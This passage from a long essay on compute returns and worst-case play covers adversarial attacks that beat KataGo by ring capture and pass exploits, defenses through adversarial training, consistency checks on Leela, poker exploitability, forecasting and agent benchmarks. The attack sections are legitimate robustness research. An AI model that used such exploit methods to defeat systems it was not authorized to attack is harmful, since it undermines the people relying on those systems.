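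Strictly speaking, the guess isn't about perfect play, because Black almost certainly has a won position with three extra stones, so every White move counts as perfect. Playing for the smallest guaranteed losing margin would narrow White's choice but would still ignore where a human is likely to go wrong. To win, White has to find moves that this particular opponent will answer badly.

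## Attacks on superhuman programs, and play against opponents who make mistakes

An opponent who only wants to beat one program can look for positions it misjudges instead of trying to play well. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to do this against KataGo. The attacking program, which amateurs can beat, won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that this version is much stronger than the best human players.

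### How the attack works

The training resembled AlphaZero's, with two changes. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's network. This requires being able to run a copy of KataGo, but not access to the numbers inside its network.

The first attacker exploited the scoring rules used in computer Go. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while the attacker's stray stones still kept some of KataGo's territory from counting. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game in its favor. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing early, this attacker lost all 1,000 games.

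They then trained a second attacker against the patched version, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. This attacker builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones from the outside. KataGo misses many chances to save the ring, and the attacker captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. It loses because it misjudges the position rather than because it settles for a move that is good enough.

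Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, a head start with which a professional would beat practically anyone. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to copy.

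Other programs have the same weakness. The attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, although it had never trained against either and its search simulated KataGo's replies instead of theirs. People using the method have also beaten both programs.

### Why KataGo misjudges rings

In Go, a group of stones is safe if it has two eyes, which are empty points that the opponent can't fill. Some eyes are false because the stones around them aren't properly connected, so the opponent can capture some of those stones separately. KataGo's creator, David Wu, explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that, as a rule of thumb, an eye is false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it.

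The rule can fail when a group forms a loop, because stones that look cut off at the eye are still connected the other way around the loop. Such loops are rare in KataGo's training games, so the network applies what it has learned from ordinary groups. Wu adds that people are not entirely sure why networks make this mistake. People also find these shapes confusing at first, but usually need only a few examples to learn them.

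The type of network was another possible cause. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighboring points, so it might have learned a local test for safety that fails on large rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this by training a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top professionals, but a retrained attacker still beat it in 78% of games by capturing a ring.

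That leaves self-play as a likely cause, as Tseng and colleagues suggest. A program that plays only copies of itself gets little training on positions that neither side would aim for. The Connect Four programs trained by self-play showed a milder form of this problem when researchers tested them on random positions.

### What more search bought

Giving KataGo more search reduced its losses, but slowly. The attacker searched only 600 positions per move, yet it won 82% of 50 games when KataGo searched a million and 72% of another 50 when KataGo searched ten million.

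By the Elo formula, KataGo was 623 points behind the attacker at 4,096 positions and 164 points behind at ten million. It gained 459 points from a little over eleven doublings, or about 41 points per doubling. For ordinary games between its networks, KataGo's developers estimate that doubling the speed adds 150 to 250 points. Their estimate comes from much shorter searches, and gains usually shrink as searches get longer, which may explain part of the difference.

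If each doubling of search adds 41 points, KataGo would need sixteen times as much search to win half its games against an opponent that amateurs can beat. Searching ten million positions already takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so each move would take most of a day.

More search helps KataGo so little because its network misjudges the positions that follow, as Leela's network did in the chess endings where its search chose a drawing move. KataGo therefore has to search far enough to reach the capture itself.

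### Defenses

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings of stones. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games, even though KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new version, and the attacker won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

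Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two defenses of their own. One defense was the transformer, and the other was nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The table shows how often a ring attacker beat each version after training against it.

| Version attacked | Defense | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
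| KataGo, 2022 | none | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | none | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | practice positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | practice positions | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | more practice positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | more practice positions | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | more practice positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| Retrained KataGo | nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
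| Transformer program | different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research. The win rates don't fall steadily over time, partly because the attackers received different amounts of training.

Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness that doesn't involve rings. An attacker trained with 6% of KataGo's compute got the December 2023 version to give away two stones. KataGo apparently played as if it could recapture, but the superko rule forbade it. The attacker won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, though it did worse against longer searches. KataGo had trained with superko, and its network even receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

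Defending against a known attack takes little compute. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took eighteen times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. But each defense covered little beyond the attacks it was trained on. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's compute, won 81% of games at 512 positions per move, again by capturing a ring. Human players see the variants as much alike and can defend against one about as easily as another.

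The defense did make the program harder to beat when it searched further. When the program searched 4,096 positions, the new attacker won only 4% of games, and training the attacker longer didn't help. Wang and colleagues think that with much more defensive training of this kind, attacking KataGo could take too much compute to be practical.

Wu's assessment is similar. KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but there are too many combinations of ring size, eyes and neighboring groups to cover them all with examples, and Wu calls the underlying problem unsolved. In August 2026, KataGo's main training run switched to transformers, which are stronger than its earlier networks, and nobody appears to have published an attack on them yet. The 2024 transformer's losses suggest that the new design alone won't remove the weakness, but that program,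 unlike KataGo, had not been trained on ring positions.

### What an attack can establish

A successful attack puts an upper limit on a program's worst-case result. The 2022 version of KataGo, searching 4,096 positions per move, has an expected score of at most about 3% against its worst-case opponent. Regan's ceilings for chess ratings assume that the best programs would score 10% to 25% against any opponent. Before these attacks, a similar assumption about KataGo would have seemed safe. The attacks make Regan's figures less certain but don't refute them, since Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

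A failed attack establishes much less than a successful one. In the nine-round experiment, three of the intermediate versions looked fairly robust because the attackers trained against them did poorly. The final attacker beat all three, even when those versions used a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck in training.

The attacks also don't measure how the worst case improves with training compute in general. To measure that, researchers would have to attack, with equal effort, a series of programs that differ only in their amount of training. In these studies, a great deal of self-play didn't remove the weakness, while a small number of well-chosen practice positions stopped one version of the attack, so how the compute is used matters at least as much here as the amount.

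The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues from these games that KataGo shouldn't be called superhuman. It describes KataGo losing from positions that a weak human player could easily win. But KataGo still beats professionals who play normally, and it was in wide use for three years before Wang and colleagues found the weakness. A program can be superhuman on average but poor in the worst case. Which of these matters depends on whether anyone is looking for the bad cases, since a bad case stops being rare once someone finds and publishes it.

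### Contradictory evaluations

Researchers can also find errors without playing a game or having an exact solver. If two positions must have the same value and a program evaluates them differently, at least one evaluation is wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied this test to Leela Chess Zero, which searched 400 positions per evaluation. Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

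| The two positions | Pairs tested | Differ by more than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board rotated or reflected, no pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Before and after Leela's preferred move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Before and after the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Colors swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

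Large contradictions are rare, but some affect play. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move the estimate fell to zero, because the move allowed White a mating attack.

The program did worst on the rotated boards, perhaps because Fluri and colleagues generated those positions at random, while the others came from real games. When the researchers searched for contradictions with an algorithm instead of picking positions at random, they found up to nine times as many. As with KataGo, the number of errors found depends on how thoroughly someone searches for them.

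With eight times as much search, contradictions fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6, or about 1.4 to 1.9 per doubling of search. At that rate, reducing them a thousandfold would take 11 to 19 doublings. In four-piece endings, each doubling cut the strong network's outcome-changing errors by a factor of 2.8, though a wrong evaluation doesn't always lead to a wrong move.

A program could pass these checks and still be wrong, since one that rated every position as a draw would never contradict itself. But the checks work in the middlegame, where no tablebase exists. Haque and colleagues mention an even simpler check. When a strong program plays itself, both colors win some games, whereas perfect play from the same starting position would produce the same result every time.

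### A mate that Leela missed

Chess composers have long looked for positions that mislead good players. One of the best known is Plaskett's Puzzle, which the Dutch composer Gijs van Breukelen created in 1970. In 1987 it stumped every player at a tournament in Brussels except Mikhail Tal, a former world champion. White is behind in material but wins by sacrificing more, and must promote some pawns to pieces other than queens.

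Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, gave Leela and Stockfish a corrected version of the puzzle, in which White can force mate in 15 moves. Stockfish found the mate after 24 minutes on an ordinary desktop processor. Leela searched 60 million positions without finding it and rated Black as clearly winning.

Leela's network gave the right first move a probability of 7.4% and a tempting capture 15.8%. The search then devoted 92.5% of its effort to the capture and 7.4%, or about 4.4 million positions, to the right move. When Maharaj and colleagues played the first move for it, Leela found the mate after 5.5 million positions, so the original search had come fairly close. If it had kept dividing its effort the same way, about 74 million positions in total might have been enough. Stockfish needed around 500 million from the position after the first move, but it searches each position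 much faster.

### The best move against a fallible opponent

The program that beats KataGo plays badly by the standard of perfect play, but it plays very well against KataGo. The difference comes from what each assumes about the replies. The recursion for V(p) assumes that the opponent always chooses the best one. Suppose instead that the opponent answers move m with reply r with a known probability P(r). The best achievable expected result, with U always measured from the player's own side, is then

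U(p) = max over moves m of the sum over replies r of P(r) × U(p·m·r)

Here p·m·r is the position after both moves. The attacker's search approximates this calculation, with KataGo's network supplying the probabilities.

A table of game-theoretic values can't show such distinctions. Suppose a player has two moves that both keep a draw. Every reply to the first also draws, but nine out of ten replies to the second lose. Both moves have the same value in the table. The formula that Anderson and colleagues fitted to human games predicts that an amateur would choose a losing reply to the second move 38% of the time, and a tournament player 8% of the time. If both sides play correctly from there, the second move raises the expected score from 0.50 to 0.69 against the amateur and to 0.54 against the tournament player. A player who could set ten such problems in a game would beat the tournament player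 58% of the time.

Against an opponent who makes mistakes, the best move is sometimes one that a perfect player would never make because it turns a draw into a loss. Such a move can still score better on average than a draw if the opponent finds the refutation less than half the time and loses otherwise.

Every move in a lost position loses, so the values can't be used to choose between them. A player can use a tablebase with depth to mate to find the longest defense, but that isn't always the hardest one to beat. Pelrine beat KataGo after giving it nine stones, which shows how much a player can recover from a lost position by knowing what the opponent gets wrong.

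In July 2026, KataGo played three games from lost positions against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, who started each game with two handicap stones. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) puts Shin's initial lead in the deciding game at 18.5 points and his chance of winning at 99%. KataGo won the first game despite the handicap. Shin won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

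羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) describes the second game in detail. Shin chose an opening that settled a large part of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up. Shin had five hours, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't calculate during Shin's turns. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first person to beat KataGo, but Pelrine had beaten it years earlier without a handicap.

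The 99% describes a game between two strong programs, and Shin's loss in the first game shows that it is a poor guide to a human player's chances. KataGo's usual search also uses its own network to predict the opponent's replies, so it doesn't look for specifically human mistakes. A version trained to look for them might have done better with the same compute. Three games are too few to measure KataGo's strength, and they don't show how many stones a perfect player could give Shin.

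Human errors also give one side an advantage in positions that programs rate as even. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (Park, 2026) examined 1,661 chess opening positions that Stockfish rated within a tenth of a pawn of equality. People reached these positions about 16 million times on Lichess in October 2025. After adjusting for the players' ratings, Park found that a typical position favored one side by about two percentage points, or about 14 rating points.

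To rule out chance, Park split the players into two groups and compared their results. If, in the first group, a position favored White by one point more than others from the same opening, it favored White by about 0.7 points more in the second. The side with the worse results also spent longer thinking. A player who chose openings by these results could gain a small advantage that Stockfish's evaluation doesn't show.

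The data don't prove that the positions cause the difference, because players who choose a line may know it better. Park plans to test this by assigning players to positions at random.

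## Returns to compute outside solved board games

The attacks on KataGo gave only an upper limit on its worst-case result. For one form of poker, researchers have calculated the worst case exactly, even though the players can't see each other's cards. Hidden cards are one way a setting can differ from solvable board games. Other settings have no turns, no finite set of positions or no written rules, which makes it harder to say what perfect play would be.

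### Hidden information

In heads-up limit Texas hold'em, two players each hold two private cards, share up to five public ones and bet in fixed amounts. The recursion for V(p) doesn't work here, because how a player should bet with one hand depends on how they would bet with other hands. If a player bet only with strong hands, an opponent who knew this would always fold to a bet. Perfect play therefore includes some bluffs, made at random with the right probabilities.

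A natural measure of the gap to optimal play in such games is exploitability, which is how much a strategy loses per game, compared with perfect play, against the opponent who does the most damage to it. In rock-paper-scissors with one point per win, a player who picks each option a third of the time has an exploitability of zero. A player who picks rock 40% of the time and the others 30% each loses 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 points per game to an opponent who always picks paper.

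In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta presented a hold'em strategy with an exploitability of 0.000986 big blinds per game, meaning that it would lose that much on average to the most damaging opponent. The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets. Luck typically moves the result of a single game by about five big blinds, so even after 60 million games, roughly a lifetime of play at twelve hours a day, the average result would still have a standard error of 0.00065 big blinds. Bowling and colleagues called the game essentially solved because even that opponent could hardly prove in a lifetime that the strategy wasn't perfect.

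The program that essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em poker worked through the whole game 1,579 times, which took 68 days on 4,800 processor cores. After each pass it recorded how much better each alternative would have done at every decision, and it then chose the better alternatives more often. For the basic version of this method, a theorem guarantees that exploitability falls at least as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of passes. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the guaranteed bound on exploitability by a factor of about three. Few other results let us predict how fast compute brings a player toward optimal play.

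Nothing similar is practical in Stratego, where each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks in one of about 1.4 × 10^33 ways. The strongest published program is probably Ataraxos, which Samuel Sokota and colleagues presented in 2025. It plays far better than the best human players. Its training cost only a few thousand dollars, while earlier projects spent millions without reaching that level. The improvement came from better methods for self-play and search. Nobody can calculate Ataraxos's exploitability, because finding the most damaging opponent would mean working through the whole game. Researchers could train an attacker, as they did against KataGo, but an attacker's failure would be only weak evidence that Ataraxos is hard to exploit.

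### Real time and unstated rules

The computer war game StarCraft II also hides much of the map, and both sides act continuously. DeepMind counted about 10^26 possible actions at each step. In 2019 its program AlphaStar reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players, after training that included opponents whose only purpose was to find its weaknesses. The rating compares AlphaStar with people, but there is no perfect player to compare it with.

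ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that don't tell the player the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model was at least as efficient as people on average, although the benchmark's designers had expected AI to need many more actions than people, even on puzzles it could solve. Progress within a puzzle was close to all-or-nothing. Once a model had worked out the mechanics, it usually needed about as many actions as a person. In Hex, by contrast, ratings rose smoothly with compute.

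### Formal mathematics

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its own language. Proving a theorem with one is like playing a one-player game. The position is the list of statements still to prove, a move is any step that the rules of logic allow, and the player wins when the list is empty. The rules are as fixed as in chess and nobody can dispute the result, but the number of possible positions is unlimited, because proofs can have any length and a step can introduce any new definition or intermediate claim.

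In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. No amount of compute can therefore produce a complete tablebase for mathematics. AI systems still proved long-open theorems in 2026. They can find some proofs without being able to decide every statement, just as chess programs can find good moves without being able to evaluate every position.

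Mathematics resembles solved games mainly in that a program can check the results. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a large set of results that OpenAI released on 6 October, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others. A proof assistant immediately rejects a step with a sign error, so a program that uses one can try millions of ideas without accepting an invalid proof.

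We learn much less from a failed proof search than from a successful one, because a program that finds nothing in a month may have been one step from a proof, or no proof may exist. Even when a theorem has been proved, showing that the proof is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter sequence of steps, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with length. A count of proved theorems can show that more compute proves more of them, but nobody knows how many a perfect prover would have proved with the same compute.

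### Weather, proteins and oil

Predictions about the physical world can be checked against measurements. Forecasters learn what the temperature was, and biologists can measure a protein's shape in the laboratory. Besides chess and Go, Thompson and colleagues studied three fields of this kind.

| Field | Measure of performance | Change per tenfold compute | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | error in three-day temperature forecasts | −0.33°F | 22 |
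| Protein folding | match with the measured structure, from 0 to 100 | +6.7 points | 5 |
| Oil drilling (BP) | success rate of exploratory offshore wells | +43 percentage points | 33 |

The weather figures are the most reliable. The average error of three-day forecasts by the US weather agency NOAA fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017, while its computing power grew by about 51% a year, or 0.18 tenfold increases a year. At 0.33°F per tenfold increase, that growth corresponds to an improvement of 0.06°F a year, or 2.7°F over the whole period. Error thus fell linearly as compute grew exponentially. NOAA's own tests of longer calculations support the view that more compute caused the improvement, though satellites and better methods surely helped too.

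At any given amount of compute, the fitted error for a five-day forecast is 0.94°F higher than for a three-day one. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the fitted error by 0.33°F, so making up the difference takes 0.94 / 0.33 = 2.85 tenfold increases, or about 700 times the compute. At NOAA's rate of growth, that increase took sixteen years.

Part of the reason is that a weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, and halving their size in all three dimensions takes eight times as much calculation. Ten times the compute therefore makes the boxes only about 2.2 times smaller in each dimension, the cube root of 10. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts reduced the width of its boxes from 210 kilometers in 1979 to 9 in 2016, which by this rule took nearly 13,000 times as much calculation. Forecasters also run a model 50 to 100 times from slightly different starting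 points to see how far the results spread.

The other part is chaos. Small errors in the starting data grow until they swamp the forecast. If errors double every day and a half, a forecast that starts with error e₀ reaches the largest tolerable error E after

t = 1.5 × log2(E / e₀) days

In that case, each tenfold improvement in the accuracy of the starting data extends the forecast by five days. The gains are smaller in the real atmosphere, because errors in small features such as individual clouds grow much faster than errors in large storms. Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that each improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. Meteorologists usually put the limit for forecasting a particular day's weather at about two weeks.

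A perfect forecaster would therefore still make errors, and the trend line doesn't show how large. Thompson and colleagues fitted forecast error with both a straight line against the logarithm of compute and a power law, in which every tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by the same percentage. For three-day forecasts, the two explain 94% and 92% of the variation, so they fit the data about equally well. But with a billion times the compute of 2017, the straight line predicts almost no error and the power law predicts 1.4°F.

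### What learned models changed

These slopes come from a period when nearly all forecasts were made by simulating physics. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, learned from 39 years of past weather instead. After about four weeks of training on 32 chips, it could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip. It beat the European Centre's main conventional forecast on about 90% of the measures tested. The European Centre added its own learned model to its operational forecasting in February 2025, after an experimental phase.

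Like the Hex programs, GraphCast uses more compute in training so that it needs less for each use. On a chart of accuracy against compute per forecast, it would lie far off the trend for conventional models. It still depends on those models, though, because they helped produce the weather records it was trained on and still help produce the starting data for each forecast. Chaos also still limits how far ahead it can forecast accurately.

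The evidence on proteins already includes such a change of method. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 publications from a biennial prediction contest and found usable compute figures for only five systems. Two of those were DeepMind's AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2, which learned from known protein structures, so the slope of 6.7 points reflects both compute and a new approach. Once DeepMind had done the training, it could predict more than 200 million structures using little compute for each.

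The line can't continue for long either, because it would reach the maximum score of 100 at about 50 times the largest amount of compute in the data. Scores will level off before that because the laboratory measurements contain errors. Above about 90 points, a mismatch between a prediction and a measurement may be caused by measurement error. The measurements thus give protein folding something close to an exact solver, but with small errors.

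The figure for oil deserves little weight. BP's compute grew 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which at 43 points per tenfold increase should have raised its success rate by 228 points. Thompson and colleagues also estimate that drilling with unchanged compute became 14 points less successful every year as the easy sites ran out, or 294 points over the same period. A success rate can't change by more than 100 points. The estimate depends on two huge trends that nearly cancel, so a small error in one would greatly change the other. It also rests on one company, since the data for ExxonMobil, Total and Chevron were too sparse or too erratic to use.

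### AI agents on open tasks

AI agents based on language models now do work for which nobody has a complete set of rules. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often the company's agents complete research tasks that staff assign them. In October they finished an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The odds of success therefore grew about 2.9-fold on the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold on the longer ones.

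Agents' success also varies widely with the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes earlier OpenAI data in which more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

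None of this measures the return to compute, because between March and October the models improved, researchers used them more, and the mix of tasks changed. Staff may also have learned which tasks to hand over to the models. To measure the return, researchers have to give the same model the same tasks with different compute budgets.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested models on seven benchmarks with budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, they ran each task both with and without telling the model whether its answers were correct. Success kept rising well beyond the usual budgets in advanced mathematics, command-line work and a broad exam of expert knowledge, but rose less on the other benchmarks. Newer models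 usually gained more from large budgets than older ones, much as Leela's stronger network gained more from search.

Repeated attempts can explain why success often rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Suppose an agent can retry each task, learns at once when it has succeeded, and has the same chance of success on every attempt at a given task. Suppose also that these chances vary across tasks and are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in a million to certainty.

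| Attempts per task | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks solved | 7% | 21% | 38% | 54% | 71% |

Each tenfold increase lets the agent solve roughly another sixth of the tasks, although it learns nothing from its failures. This gain depends on feedback, since an agent that can't tell a right answer from a wrong one gains much less from a thousand attempts. In the experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, telling the model whether it was right helped most on the exam and on one of the software benchmarks.

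Returns to compute can also stop. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) compared settings that make a model reason for longer. Going from low to high effort used 0.99 million more tokens and raised success from 69.7% to 78.4%. Going from high to maximum used another 0.80 million and produced no measurable gain. Of those last extra tokens, 81% went to tasks whose outcome didn't change, and 12% went to failures that turned into successes.

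Some apparent slowdowns are logarithmic returns plotted on a linear scale. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), agents tried to improve another model's benchmark scores. On school arithmetic problems, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens added 2.1 points. This fits logarithmic returns, because the second half of any budget is only one doubling. If the agent had gone through ten doublings and each brought the same gain, the last would supply a tenth of the total. The evidence for a real ceiling comes from the harder tasks, where agents that started with the wrong strategy used more tokens only to refine it.

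An agent's results depend partly on how it divides its budget. Liu and colleagues compared ways of dividing 100 million tokens on a puzzle about packing shapes tightly. Three separate sessions finished 264 rating points ahead of one long session and 355 points ahead of ten short ones. A lead of 264 points means a better solution about 82% of the time. A fresh start gives the agent another chance to pick a good strategy, but the session must be long enough to develop it.

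Some of the evidence is observational. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), runs in which coding agents used more of their allotted compute scored higher, with a correlation of 0.55 across 312 runs after holding the agent and model fixed. But an agent may keep going because its search is going well, so the correlation doesn't show that forcing the other runs to use more compute would have raised their scores.

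### A slope without an end point

Within the range they cover, these experiments can measure how much the next tenfold increase in spending adds. Nobody can compute the best possible result, so the experiments can't show how far an agent remains from it. As in unsolved games, a curve that flattens doesn't show that the agent is near the optimum. The curve may flatten because of the test itself, and McFadyen and colleagues list time limits, caps on the number of steps and poor handling of long records among the possible reasons.

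Human results can show that an agent falls short of the optimum, but not that it has reached it. In the programming contest where the best people overtook the agents after several days, the agents clearly had room to improve, but the people may have had room too. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgment in AI experiments, uses the best human attempt on each task as its standard. An agent that beats this standard shows only that the human attempt wasn't optimal.

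Even the slope depends on the scale used to measure performance. Liu and colleagues give the example of packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. Raising the sum from 1 to 2 is trivial, while raising it from 2.634 to 2.635 set a record. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores generally show which of two models is better but not by how much. Ratings avoid some of this problem because they use only the order of the results. But a gain of 100 points then means that an agent beats its earlier self more often, which is little evidence of how much more useful its new solutions are.

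Tasks with a yes-or-no outcome have a fixed maximum score of 100%, but that maximum applies only to the tasks in the test, and developers replace tests as models master them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### The falling price of a fixed score

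When there is no known optimum to compare against, another approach is to track the price of reaching a fixed score. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents per question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

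Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold in games. They fell fastest, 75-fold a year, just after a model first reached a score, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Estimates also vary with the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the yearly fall at 5- to 10-fold and cites earlier estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold.

Cheaper hardware accounts for only a small part of the fall in the price of a given score. Roodman and Bye find that, on a logarithmic scale, this price fell six times as fast as the price of compute. Compute became about 1.5 times cheaper each year, which leaves a factor of 8.5 a year for everything else, including better training, smaller models and lower profit margins. One reader, Nils Lehr, objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so part of the fall may be a subsidy from investors. Similarly, in computer chess, better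 software on the same machine brought gains comparable to those from decades of faster hardware.

If the cost of the task at hand falls 13-fold a year, a fixed budget buys a little more than one tenfold step every year. But the estimate covers only scores that some model has already reached, so it doesn't show what the next score will cost, or whether any budget can buy it today. Another reader pointed out that real work also requires retries, checks and a person to approve the result, and expected those costs to fall much more slowly.

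Tests on real work suggest that benchmark scores leave out a good deal. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of an employee. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) also concludes from early evidence that it cannot yet. An employee's standard is only what somebody considers good enough, so even if a model met it, we would not know how far its work was from the best possible.

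## Does the record of games carry over to open environments?

The researchers who solved Connect Four, checkers and small chess endings knew all the rules. They could see the whole position, try as many moves as their computers had time for, and read off the result when the game ended. Business, politics and scientific research usually lack at least one of these conditions, and some missing conditions weaken the comparison with games more than others do.

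### What fails without each condition

A solver needs complete rules because it counts a position as lost only after checking every legal move, and a move missing from the list might have saved the game. Lists of real options are rarely complete. *Rich domain*, an entry by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on the website Arbital, describes an evolutionary algorithm that designed a clock circuit by wiring transistors into a radio. An engineer listing possible designs would be unlikely to include that one. Yudkowsky also ranks settings by how hard it is to set limits on what can happen in them, and puts physical tic-tac-toe above abstract Go. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* explains that every game takes place inside the real world, where a player can do things that are not moves.

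Hidden information makes calculation harder but not always impossible. In limit hold'em, researchers could list every possible deal and still get very close to perfect play. It is worse when nobody can list or measure the state precisely enough. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* works through a simplified machine in which a ball bounces between three round disks. If two balls start slightly apart, the curved disk sends them off at different angles. By the next disk the distance between them has grown by a factor of at least 2L/R, where L is the distance between disks and R is their radius. With L = 5 cm and R = 2 cm, that factor is five. An initial error e therefore grows to e × 5^N after N bounces, and the ball is unpredictable once the error reaches the radius of a disk:

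N = log(R / e) / log 5

If a player can place the ball to within a micrometer, the formula gives about six predictable bounces. Placing it ten thousand times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, gives just under twelve. Like search depth in chess, the number of bounces grows with the logarithm of the effort. But here the effort has to go into measurement, because the rules are already easy to calculate. Quantum mechanics prevents measurements much finer than the width of an atom.

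Calculation also can't replace missing observations. Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence watching a video of a falling apple would have general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* objects that a practically infinite number of possible universes fit those three frames. A faster computer can list more of these universes but can't determine from those frames which one is real.

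Programs that learn by self-play also depend on a simulator they can run freely. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, points out that reinforcement learning has had its most impressive successes where a perfect simulator exists. Elsewhere, an agent can learn a simulator from data, but the simulator may be badly wrong about situations the data don't cover. One of Jeen's experiments gives an idea of how much practice helps. An agent had to heat and cool three simulated buildings after exploring each for only three hours. Jeen compared it with an ordinary controller that followed fixed rules and with a second agent that had practiced for ten simulated years in each building.

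| Building | Emissions with fixed rules (tonnes of CO₂) | Three hours of exploring | Ten years of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed use | 68.1 | 46.7 | 45.5 |
| Offices | 9.6 | 10.5 | 8.1 |
| Seminar center | 19.7 | 20.0 | 19.8 |

The practiced agent's emissions were 23% lower than the newcomer's in the offices but less than 3% lower in the other two buildings. The two agents used different learning methods, so practice may not explain the whole difference. Still, losing free simulation evidently hurts performance much more in some tasks than in others.

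Retrograde analysis needs final positions because it works backward from finished games, but a program can also approximate optimal values for some processes that never end. Suppose such a process gives points along the way, and a point at the next step is worth 0.99 of a point now. The program can start with any guess at the values and repeatedly apply a recursion like the one for V(p). Each pass reduces the largest error by at least 1%, so about 460 passes reduce it a hundredfold. This works as long as the program has the rules, the states and the score.

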